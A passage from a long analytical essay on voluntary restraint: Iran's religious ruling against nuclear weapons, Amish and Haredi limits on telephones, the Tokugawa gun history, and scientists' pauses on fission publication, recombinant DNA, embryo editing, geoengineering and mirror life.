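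On the opposite view, the ruling was diplomatic cover. It demanded little of Iran, it had no fixed text, and officials cited it when inspectors asked awkward questions. The New York Times quoted analysts who thought that Khamenei wanted to keep his intentions ambiguous, hoping to deter attacks without building a weapon. A fatwa against the bomb and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% would together serve that purpose well. If so, the strategy failed badly. Mohammad Ali Shabani, editor of a regional news site, said that Iranians had "paid for a bomb they didn't have".

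But Iranians who want the bomb could ignore a fatwa that was only cover for foreigners. Naderi instead talked about what the next fatwa would say, a state-appointed preacher asked for a proposal to the leader, and a general carefully explained that jurists may reach different conclusions. In April 2025, Khamenei's adviser Ali Larijani had warned that an attack could force Iran to build nuclear weapons despite the prohibition. All of them treated the ruling as something Iran would have to deal with before building a bomb.

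This supports the more modest view that the ruling made it harder to change course. Khamenei had called the bomb a sin for two decades, so ordering one would have damaged his religious authority. A public reversal would also have alerted Israel and the United States. Inside Iran, officials who opposed the bomb for practical reasons could cite Khamenei's religious objection, which was safer than admitting to generals that they feared sanctions.

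A religious ruling against building a bomb changes a leader's decision only when that decision is otherwise close. Suppose he thinks a bomb is worth 10 to his country and expects sanctions and the risk of attack to do 9 in harm. If reversing the ruling would add another 2 in harm, he won't build. If the bomb were worth only 7, he would have held back without the ruling, and if a war raised its value to 15, he would build despite the ruling. Nobody outside Khamenei's circle knows how close his decision was.

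The wars seem to have changed the other numbers. Sina Toossi, an analyst in Washington, told the New York Times that supporters of restraint now struggle to explain what Iran gained by staying below the nuclear threshold, since its enemies attacked anyway. The former diplomat Kourosh Ahmadi replied in effect that building a bomb would make another attack more likely. Both were arguing about Iran's security rather than whether God permits the bomb.

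Khamenei's limit on missile range can be roughly compared with the nuclear ruling. Isfahani says that Iran had capped its missiles at 2,000 kilometres, reaffirmed the cap days before the 2026 war, and then fired two towards Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, on 20 March. Tehran denied the launch. The nuclear ruling has outlasted the missile cap, at least formally, which might mean that a religious limit is harder to drop than a military one. But the comparison proves little, because launching a missile takes a few minutes, while building a bomb in a bombed-out programme could take much longer.

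The public record is thin, but I think the cost-of-reversal view fits the evidence best, and only as an addition to the treaty, the sanctions and the threat of attack. It also explains why Khamenei's death matters. Mojtaba never staked his own reputation on the ban, so he can abandon it with less damage to his reputation than his father could. Araghchi told Carlson that Iran's political system had survived because it rests on institutions and not individuals, but by his own account the nuclear ruling had rested on one man.

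### What the bans had in common

Each of these bans required people to keep refusing something they could have had at short notice. Kings kept their archers for wars against non-Christians, pharmacies sold the pill to people the ban did not cover, and Iran kept its centrifuges running. In the experiments with repeated choices, many participants who behaved well in one round behaved badly in another, and people under a ban of this kind face the choice many times.

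The people under each ban also had a lot of control over how it was interpreted. A king decided that his own war was just. Catholic couples consulted their consciences, sometimes with a bishop's encouragement. Khamenei was the authority on his own ruling and could have found that circumstances had changed. None of them had to reject their faith to do what they wanted, which made disobedience much easier for a believer.

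The religious authorities also had no reliable way to catch and punish offenders. Excommunication was a frightening penalty, but the medieval Church would have had to impose it on most of the rulers whose support it needed. The modern Church can't check whether couples use contraception. In Iran, only international inspectors checked the uranium. They were there under a treaty, and Iran has barred them from its nuclear sites since the attacks.

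## How have some communities given up useful technologies for generations?

Some small religious communities have relied on close ties between neighbours to keep useful devices out of their homes for a century or more. An Amish farmer who ran a telephone line to his house would soon hear about it from his neighbours, unlike a Catholic couple using contraception. The historical record doesn't support many writers' belief that the whole of Japan gave up the gun in much the same spirit under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603 to 1867).

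### How an Amish district decides

The Amish trace their churches to Jakob Ammann, an Anabaptist reformer in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Anabaptists are Protestants who baptise only people old enough to choose it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, in 3,285 districts (congregations) of roughly 20 to 40 households each.

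These communities are selective about technology. Almost all Amish rule out a few things, such as television, but according to Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand*, they usually ask how a device would affect the community. They worry mainly that it will let its owner get by without other people. Many Amish will hire a driver but not own a car, because someone who has to ask for a lift still depends on somebody else.

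Each district has an Ordnung, a set of rules that members learn by living under them and almost never write down. Members review it twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for the district, though he can delay a vote or ignore an innovation that members are gradually adopting.

A new device usually arrives before there is any rule about it. Somebody tries it, the neighbours talk, and people look at what nearby districts are doing. If it causes no trouble, it may become normal without a formal decision. If it causes trouble, the church may ask those who tried it to give it up, sometimes after several years. Districts can experiment this way because they can later remove a device such as a telephone.

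Amish people join the church as young adults. At baptism they promise to obey the Ordnung, the church's rules, and according to Elizabethtown College they know that the church may discipline or even excommunicate them if they break that promise. Members shun people who are excommunicated, typically by refusing to eat or do business with them, until they confess and return. Members generally don't shun people who grew up Amish but never joined the church, because those people broke no promise. Teenagers have more freedom for the same reason. Amish America's *Not An Outhouse* describes an Amish woman who had no email of her own but occasionally sent messages through her unbaptised daughter's smartphone.

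At least 85% of Amish children join the church. With five children per couple, about four stay, and the population doubles about every 20 years. If everyone who stayed married and had five children, the population would hold steady even if only 40% stayed. Its growth is therefore weak evidence that the limits on technology are attractive. Hardin feared that people who show restraint would leave fewer successors than people who don't, but the opposite has happened with the Amish because they combine restraint with large families.

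We also don't know how many would stay if leaving were easier. Most Amish finish school after the eighth grade, and someone who leaves may lose most of the people she knows. Some people still leave. *She left Amish life. Now millions watch her cook in Amish dress* (Murphy, 2026) profiles Lovina Zook, who fled the community and now reinterprets its traditions for an online audience, using technology it had forbidden her.

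### The telephone since 1910

Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the households gave up their phones together. Leaders also feared that the telephone would distract families and bring the outside world into the home, according to Peaceful Societies (2007). This case comes close to passing all four tests for restraint by values alone. The families already had the technology, they found it useful, they gave it up for the sake of their religious community, and no law made them do it.

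Amish families who had given up home telephones still needed to make some calls, so groups of them put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Farmers could use the booths to reach people at a distance, but they were inconvenient for gossiping all evening.

Stricter rules could divide a church. According to *Shunning The Telephone* in Invention & Technology, a leader of the Old Order Mennonites, who are closely related to the Amish, allowed telephones for lay members but not for clergy in 1907. He did so after a conservative deacon begged him to avoid a split. Mennonite groups in Ohio and Indiana did split.

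Amish business owners gradually moved their phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise that the best time to call is between 6:30 and 7:00 a.m., when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. In the early 1990s, builders began carrying mobile phones on sites without landlines. One man told Nolt that mobile phones became "okay 2.0" because churches had accepted landlines in some circumstances.

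Texting, cameras and especially the internet made the mobile phone much more controversial. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given his up warned young people in Lancaster that such a phone isolates its user. He thought people couldn't make consistently good choices alone, and a phone in a pocket hides their choices from everyone who might help. It also hides them from anyone who might enforce the rules.

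Amish districts have very different rules about telephones. Mobile phones are common among the Amish around Shipshewana, Indiana, while the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York won't speak into any telephone and ask their neighbours to call for them. Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had members exchange their mobile phones for a box that connects an ordinary cordless handset to the wireless network. Members can take the box to a building site, but it can't send texts or open web pages, and it is hard to hide. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar device, powered from a car's cigarette lighter, that caused much debate in one settlement.

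Other Amish districts never really decided whether to allow a technology. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* notes that once most members of a church use something, its leaders find it harder to speak out against it. A rule can also stay in force while people find another way to get what it was meant to keep out. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT from his flip phone to research an excavating machine.

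### What restraint costs an Amish business

An Amish deli owner named Ben told Michigan Public (2013) that he kept his accounts with pencil and paper and would "really love to have Quickbooks", but was reluctant to get the computer it would require.

Others find ways around the limits. A contractor may use power tools at a customer's site that he couldn't use in his home workshop. A company can operate well outside the Ordnung if a non-Amish partner owns 51% of it, since the Amish partner has given up control. Allen Hoover has spent 21 years supplying text-based computers to Amish and Mennonite businesses, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it "has not made me a popular person" (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026).

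Competitive pressure has clearly affected the Amish. More of them now run businesses instead of farms, which Michigan Public gives as one reason they have been adopting technology faster. Business owners argued especially hard for phones during and after the 2009 recession, when competition for customers increased. The limits have loosened most at work and held best in schools and homes, where going without screens doesn't lose sales. Hardin or Hobbes would have expected this, although the process has been slow.

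### Kosher phones

Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews, who make up about an eighth of Israel's population, have tried to control the mobile phone by redesigning it. RNS's *Israel's new policy on 'kosher cellphones' is an abomination for Haredi rabbis* describes how a rabbinical committee worked with Israel's three major mobile companies to create a "kosher" phone, which blocks messaging, video, radio and the internet. The companies gave these phones their own range of numbers, so anyone can tell from the number whether a phone is kosher.

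The phone number makes informal sanctions easy to apply. Parents without an approved number can't enrol their children in Haredi schools. A man with an unapproved phone can't count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. Families also avoid arranging marriages with the children of smartphone users, so a parent who might risk his own reputation also has to consider his daughter's marriage prospects. *The smartphone and its punishment* finds that the rabbis' resistance escalated over 20 years as mobile phones spread through the community. Some enforcement has been criminal, with attacks on phone shops and their customers in Jerusalem.

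Some Haredim get around these restrictions by carrying two phones. Tzarich Iyun's *What's Kosher About Kosher Phones?* points out that a kosher number proves only that its owner has a kosher phone. In August 2026, Isaac Amit, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, said that a significant percentage of Haredim had "one kosher phone for show" and a smartphone, according to The Yeshiva World's *Arrogance* (2026). The Haredi party Shas accused him of mocking the public it represents, Israel National News' *'Brazen mockery'* (2026) reports. Nobody seems to have reliable figures. One Haredi estate agent told RNS that he revered his rabbis but couldn't do his job without a smartphone.

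Certification has problems too. In 2012 the prominent rabbi Chaim Kanievsky compared the destructive power of smartphones to that of weapons. A year later a phone company was selling smartphones with a rabbi's certificate, according to The Forward's *Kosher Smart Phone Arrives as Ultra-Orthodox Tech Taboo Shifts*. In September 2026, The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* reported that phones approved for students at a Jerusalem religious college had a loophole that let the students install almost any app.

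The system also depends on outside help. In 2007 Israel required mobile companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched provider, but later agreements exempted kosher numbers. In 2022 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, adopted rules that would let people move a kosher number to an unrestricted phone, which would have made the number useless to schools trying to identify smartphone owners. A law of July 2026 makes kosher phones easier to live with by requiring public bodies to send voice messages to people who can't receive digital ones, according to ערוץ 7's *בשורה לבעלי הטלפונים הכשרים* (2026).

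More troublingly, the committee blocked calls from the phones to welfare agencies, support centres for victims of domestic and sexual violence, and organisations that help people leave the community. A woman who accepts the rules under those conditions may be sincere, but her obedience is much weaker evidence of sincerity than the vote of an Amish member who could have left at eighteen.

### Do costly rules hold a community together?

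In 2003, the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler tested whether strict rules help communities keep their members, using records of 83 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. They counted the burdensome requirements each commune imposed, such as giving up alcohol and tobacco, fasting, dressing alike or cutting ties with outsiders.

Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these requirements as secular ones, and they lasted longer. In the larger set of 200 communes that Sosis had studied earlier, 39% of the religious ones and 6% of the secular ones still existed after 20 years. Religious communes that demanded more survived longer, but extra demands made no difference to the survival of secular communes.

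One explanation is that demanding rules keep out people who want the benefits of membership without doing their share. Suppose the meals and help in a commune are worth 5 units to anyone who joins. Following its rules might be a burden of only 2 units for a believer, because she thinks God approves of them, but 6 for an idler. Only the believer gains by joining, so the idler stays away. Sosis thinks such rules work better in religious groups because people are less inclined to ask what a sacred rule is for.

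The records can't establish that strict rules caused communes to survive, since a commune whose members were already devoted could demand more of them. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they took other factors into account. Survival depended instead on a commune's population and age, and on whether it owned its land. Shared faith and strict rules didn't guarantee survival even in the nineteenth century, when most religious communes were gone within 20 years.

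### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to Japan in 1543, and Japanese gunsmiths copied and improved them. By 1575, as Kirkus Reviews summarises the book, the gun had beaten the sword. After 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived under Commodore Perry. Perrin thought this should encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons, and a text on the Nippon Foundation website quotes him calling it a model for the whole world. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but couldn't see how it proved Perrin's further claim that a society can prosper without economic growth.

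Since the 1980s, Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account that Japan gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their evidence, much of it from official counts of guns. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households around Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, and by 1836 the villages there had 586. After a major uprising in 1637 and 1638, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639, at the time when Perrin says the country was abandoning guns. Samurai Archives cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any given time.

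Lauro (2012) finds in *Displaying Authority* that warriors taught marksmanship as a martial art and carried guns in parades, weddings and funerals, although writers who follow Perrin often say that samurai thought guns unmanly. A painted screen of a 1642 procession shows ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers, which suggests that warriors felt more pride than shame in their guns.

Japan did restrain violence. Villagers mostly used guns to scare boar and deer away from their crops, and if they took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. Lords generally didn't shoot at villagers either. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement, and it looks like a real norm, since a lord who broke it could lose his legitimacy with villagers. But the state also punished private violence severely. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in a village whose members used weapons in a dispute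 over land or water.

In early modern Japan, domains registered villagers' guns, and villages decided who could keep one. One man lost the use of his gun because his neighbours thought him selfish. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, says the shogunate tightly restricted making and possessing guns. But Howell's *Making Sense of Senseless Violence in Early Meiji Japan* says the authorities rarely tried to limit ownership except in the late seventeenth century and the 1850s and 1860s. Practice varied between domains, and officials seem to have cared more about what people did with guns than about how many they had.

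Perrin was right that Japanese gun technology fell behind. Lauro attributes the decline to the absence of war, restrictions on weapons and limited contact with other countries. The Tokugawa had defeated their last serious rivals by 1615, and they confined Dutch traders to an artificial islet at Nagasaki. With no war to win and no foreign army nearby, a lord had little to gain from a better musket. Japan therefore meets neither the condition that the actor stood to gain from the technology nor the condition that it faced no legal penalty.

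Perry's arrival in 1853 led the shogunate and its domestic enemies to buy modern foreign weapons, which they used against each other in a civil war in 1868. The new government that emerged from the war created a modern army in 1873. According to Enomoto, Japan's strict gun laws today date from the American-led occupation after 1945, which ordered Japan to disarm its civilians, and not from Tokugawa rule.

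### Who protects the people who hold back?

The Amish refuse military service and have never had to defend a border. Many Haredi men have also stayed out of Israel's army. Both communities live in countries that protect them with advanced weapons, so they can give up technologies without worrying that an enemy will conquer them. Tokugawa Japan was similarly protected by the sea and by internal peace, and its rulers abandoned their old muskets soon after that protection failed.

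Outsiders also make restraint easier by continuing to use what the community gives up. An Amish family without a car can hire a neighbour to drive them, and a district's wireless phone box works only because a phone company built the network. If everyone else lived like the Amish, the Amish would find it much harder to do without these technologies.

Members who can't accept the rules can leave, so those who remain are more willing to follow them, but this does nothing to reduce the use of the technology elsewhere. A whole country can't rely on dissenters leaving. The Tokugawa forbade their subjects to go abroad, and controlled guns with registers and the threat of death. Rules are also easier to enforce when violations are visible. Neighbours enforced the rule against home telephones for decades, but have had far more trouble with phones that fit in a pocket.

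The Amish and the Haredim limit devices mainly because of how those devices affect the people who use them. An Amish district that removes its telephones gets quieter evenings even if every other house in Pennsylvania keeps one. But refusing to make an engineered virus would not make a district safer unless everyone else refused too.

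## Have scientists stopped their own research on moral grounds?

Scientists have postponed experiments and kept results secret because they feared what others might do with them. But they have rarely stopped a whole line of research for long without help from governments or funders. If some scientists stop, another laboratory may go ahead, just as one might if an Amish district refused to make an engineered virus.

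### Szilard and the chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since the early 1930s that such a chain reaction could power a bomb. In 1939, as a refugee in New York, he tried to stop physicists from publishing results that would help Nazi Germany build one. He wasn't asking anyone to stop the research itself.

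*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how close Szilard came to persuading physicists to delay publishing their discoveries. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with most of his colleagues. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who made a discovery first. The journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. By early April, Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a rival team in Washington had agreed to cooperate.

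Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to keep its results secret. Joliot-Curie believed that scientists should share their work openly, and he and his colleagues thought the secrets would reach Germany anyway. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. If others published first, the team might lose the credit and then the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had also led them to think that the Americans had already published the main result.

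The French were in something like the assurance game, and they expected their rivals to publish. Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, but the French believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to measure the neutrons. The pact between the two laboratories failed partly because of this mistake. Fermi had added to the French suspicion by writing to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work two days after Szilard's first letter, without mentioning secrecy.

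On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted German scientists to write to two government ministries, and official research began in Germany and Britain.

Szilard's plan worked a year later. In the spring of 1940 an American government committee left censorship to the physicists, and Szilard persuaded several of them to withhold papers. One was by Louis Turner of Princeton, who had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission. Breit expected to print the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

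Withholding one result may have affected the war. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it can be used to slow them down inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this quiet, but eventually did so after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

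The silence may also have alerted the Soviet Union. In early 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission and found that papers on the subject had stopped appearing. He inferred that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April. Soviet spies had already reported on the British programme in 1941, so it is hard to tell how much difference his letter made.

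The physicists of 1940 kept their research secret without any law requiring it, but by then secrecy was in their country's interest as well as a matter of conscience. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the secrecy plan six months earlier. Szilard had noticed that secrecy was hardest on young physicists who had not yet established a reputation, and he suggested a fund to top up their salaries.

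### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

By 1974 many laboratories could make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would copy DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The signers had no power to enforce the request, but nobody is known to have ignored it, even though doing so could have let a scientist make an important discovery before rivals did.

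About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed. Lawyers warned them that laboratories might have to pay for any harm their experiments caused. The scientists agreed to keep a few experiments off limits and resume most of the work with precautions that increased with the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. For most of the work, the pause had lasted about seven months.

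In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on those discussions. Laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants, so rules enforced through funding had replaced the voluntary pause within two years. Private companies could legally ignore the guidelines, though most said they would follow them.

In 1977, while racing a Harvard team to copy the gene for rat insulin, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified under its new rules. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with approved material. A Senate subcommittee later questioned them about it.

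Critics thought Asilomar was too narrow because the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and human genetic engineering, which worried many outsiders more. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it.

Others thought the scientists were protecting themselves from Congress, which might have written stricter rules. Some of the scientists also had money at stake. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on a gene-splicing method developed by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

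The critics were right about the agenda, and fear of Congress probably did help the scientists agree at Asilomar. But self-interest doesn't explain the letter very well. Few people outside biology knew about the risk until biologists announced it, so the easiest way to avoid regulation would have been to say nothing.

The 1974 pause therefore comes closer to passing the four tests for restraint by values alone than almost any other scientific moratorium. The signers could do the experiments, wanted the results, held back mainly for other people's safety and faced no legal penalty. But they asked for very little, and one of them, James Watson, was already arguing at Asilomar that the pause should end.

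### Heritable gene editing

Berg and another signer of the 1974 letter, David Baltimore, helped write a similar statement about human embryos in 2015. By then a tool called Crispr had made it fairly easy to alter DNA at a chosen point. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations.

The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gives the conclusions of the committee, chaired by Baltimore, that organised an international summit. The committee thought it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. It supported laboratory research on embryos in the meantime. It set no penalty and did not say who would decide when society had reached a consensus.

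In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The norm against edited babies had led him to work in secret. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some objected privately, but the norm was too weak to make any of them report him or raise a public alarm.

In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that the court also convicted two colleagues, and that a third edited baby had been born. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports the court's finding that He had taken up the work after learning that it could make money. The charge was illegal medical practice because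 China had no criminal law specifically against editing babies until 2021.

In March 2019, eighteen researchers from seven countries called for a global moratorium of about five years on using edited sperm, eggs or embryos to make children (Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*). They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of Crispr. MIT Technology Review reported that the moratorium would be voluntary and that the NIH supported it. Most of the signers had no plans to create gene-edited babies, so they gave up little by calling for the moratorium.

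Companies with such plans appeared six years later. In August 2025 Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company, Manhattan Project (later Manhattan Genomics), wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Another start-up, Preventive, has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025), and its backers include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. KQED reported that Preventive's executives had said privately that a couple with a genetic disease was interested in taking part. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said Preventive would first do enough laboratory research to show that editing was safe.

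Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started Origin Genomics to continue the work. By September the new company was testing its technology on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*).

Very few families need embryo editing to avoid a disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. Other couples at risk can usually have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one. A company that treated twelve cases a year for ten years would have to charge $250,000 a birth to recover $30 million, before running costs. There may be thousands of suitable couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but few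 could pay that much.

Investors who want a large return therefore have a reason to look beyond rare diseases. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that heritable editing was only for enhancement, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Intelligence depends on so many genes that experts doubt editing would raise it much. If some parents did buy such changes, others might reluctantly follow to keep their children from falling behind.

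American companies face legal as well as moral constraints on editing embryos. For about ten years Congress has attached a provision to its spending bills that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that this provision has "held a line". The Broad Institute, which controls important Crispr patents, also forbids heritable editing in its licences. Fortune counts 70 countries that outlaw embryo editing or bar it through funding rules.

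The law does not apply abroad, however. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country, and thought a well-funded group could probably do it within 12 to 24 months. Three scientific and industry societies estimated in May 2025 that the safety research alone would take much more than a decade. Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, while Tie says Origin Genomics will work only in the United States. Technical problems also hold everyone back for now, because Crispr often edits only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely remove only a few to check.

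Some governments are still deciding whether to allow heritable genome editing. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidelines on the practice in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether the country should ever permit it. That month the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in a medical journal for standards backed by international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

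### Solar geoengineering

The idea of cooling the planet was proposed in 1974, but climate scientists mostly avoided researching it for about thirty years. Many feared that governments would use the prospect of a cheap remedy as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Scientists gave up little by avoiding the subject, because they had plenty of other climate questions to study.

Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, weakened the taboo in 2006 by arguing in *Climatic Change* for research on spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere. His reason was that attempts to cut emissions had been so disappointing. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that some people had opposed publication even after reviewers had approved the essay. AI Impacts thinks prestigious individuals have unusual influence in small scientific communities.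 The surge in papers that followed supports this, and suggests that many researchers had stayed away from the subject to avoid their colleagues' disapproval rather than for reasons of conscience.

AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that its benefits in the middle of this century would be worth trillions of dollars, or 100 to 10,000 times the cost. Warming has not yet become very costly, and geoengineering could cool the planet within months or years, so AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has used it yet. So far the taboo has prevented experiments rather than large-scale use.

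If those cost estimates are right, dozens of governments could each afford to cool the planet alone. To prevent this, a taboo among scientists would have to influence all of them, including any whose people were dying in heatwaves.

The taboo has most affected people who cared about approval. Harvard researchers who wanted to release a small amount of material from a balloon set up an independent advisory committee to review the project. They planned a test flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, but called it off in 2021 after the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people there, objected. They abandoned the project in 2024.

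Two entrepreneurs had meanwhile begun releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022, without asking anyone. Their company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" to the public. The amounts released are far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico's government announced in response in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. A much better funded start-up, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop reflective particles, and says it would use them only if governments asked it to.

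Hardin predicted this kind of result, in which the people most sensitive to a moral appeal leave the field to those less sensitive to it. Stardust, unlike Make Sunsets, has at least promised to wait for permission. But the researchers who stopped were the ones who had planned to publish their results and had invited outsiders to review their plans.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

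In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, described in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. One of them, the University of Minnesota biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell herself but gave up after studying the risks. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

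Adamala lost a research project, but medicine would lose less, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell. These molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The group therefore asked scientists to give up making the organism but continue most of the profitable work.

Nobody could break the agreement today, because scientists can't yet create mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says they might be able to in the next ten to thirty years. That delay makes it much easier to agree now, but it also means we can learn little from the agreement about how people will behave when a laboratory is a year from success.

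It is also hard to say how far research should be allowed to go. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone agrees on the danger, but finds that preventing mirror life is harder than this agreement suggests. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu's laboratory in China has already made mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and RNA.

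*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban, or at least heavy restrictions, on mirror life. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. In November 2026 Glickstein still described the policy discussions as emerging, so the halt depends mainly on what scientists and their funders choose to do.

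### Why some pauses held

Voluntary restraint is easier when only a few groups can do the work, but those groups must also know how few they are. In 1939 two laboratories were enough for Szilard's plan to fail. In 1974 many more could splice genes, yet the pause held, probably because the field's leading figures had signed the letter publicly and would have heard about a rival's experiment. Edited embryos are harder to track because thousands of laboratories use Crispr and fertility clinics protect their patients' privacy.

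In the pauses that held, scientists also gave up little or stopped only briefly. The Columbia physicists of 1940 kept their claim to be first, the gene splicers waited seven months, and mirror biologists can still make drugs. By contrast, French physicists feared losing their research money in 1939, and the embryo-editing companies would have no business if they agreed to stop. We have no example of scientists giving up a very profitable technology for decades on moral grounds alone.

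Journal editors and funders can often hold back more easily than researchers can, because they aren't competing for discoveries. An editor who delays a paper on fission doesn't lose a discovery to rivals in Paris, and an NIH official doesn't lose a prize when a grantee has to wait. A few editors or funders can also influence a whole field. Breit needed the cooperation of only a handful of editors, which was much easier to get than separate promises from every physicist.

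But these gatekeepers have power only over people who need them. Journals rejected He Jiankui's paper on the twins, but the twins had already been born. Preventive and Stardust raised their money from private investors and can build their businesses without publishing. When the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, most of the people who could splice genes depended on public grants. If mirror life becomes possible in 2045, the laboratories able to make it may not depend on public money.

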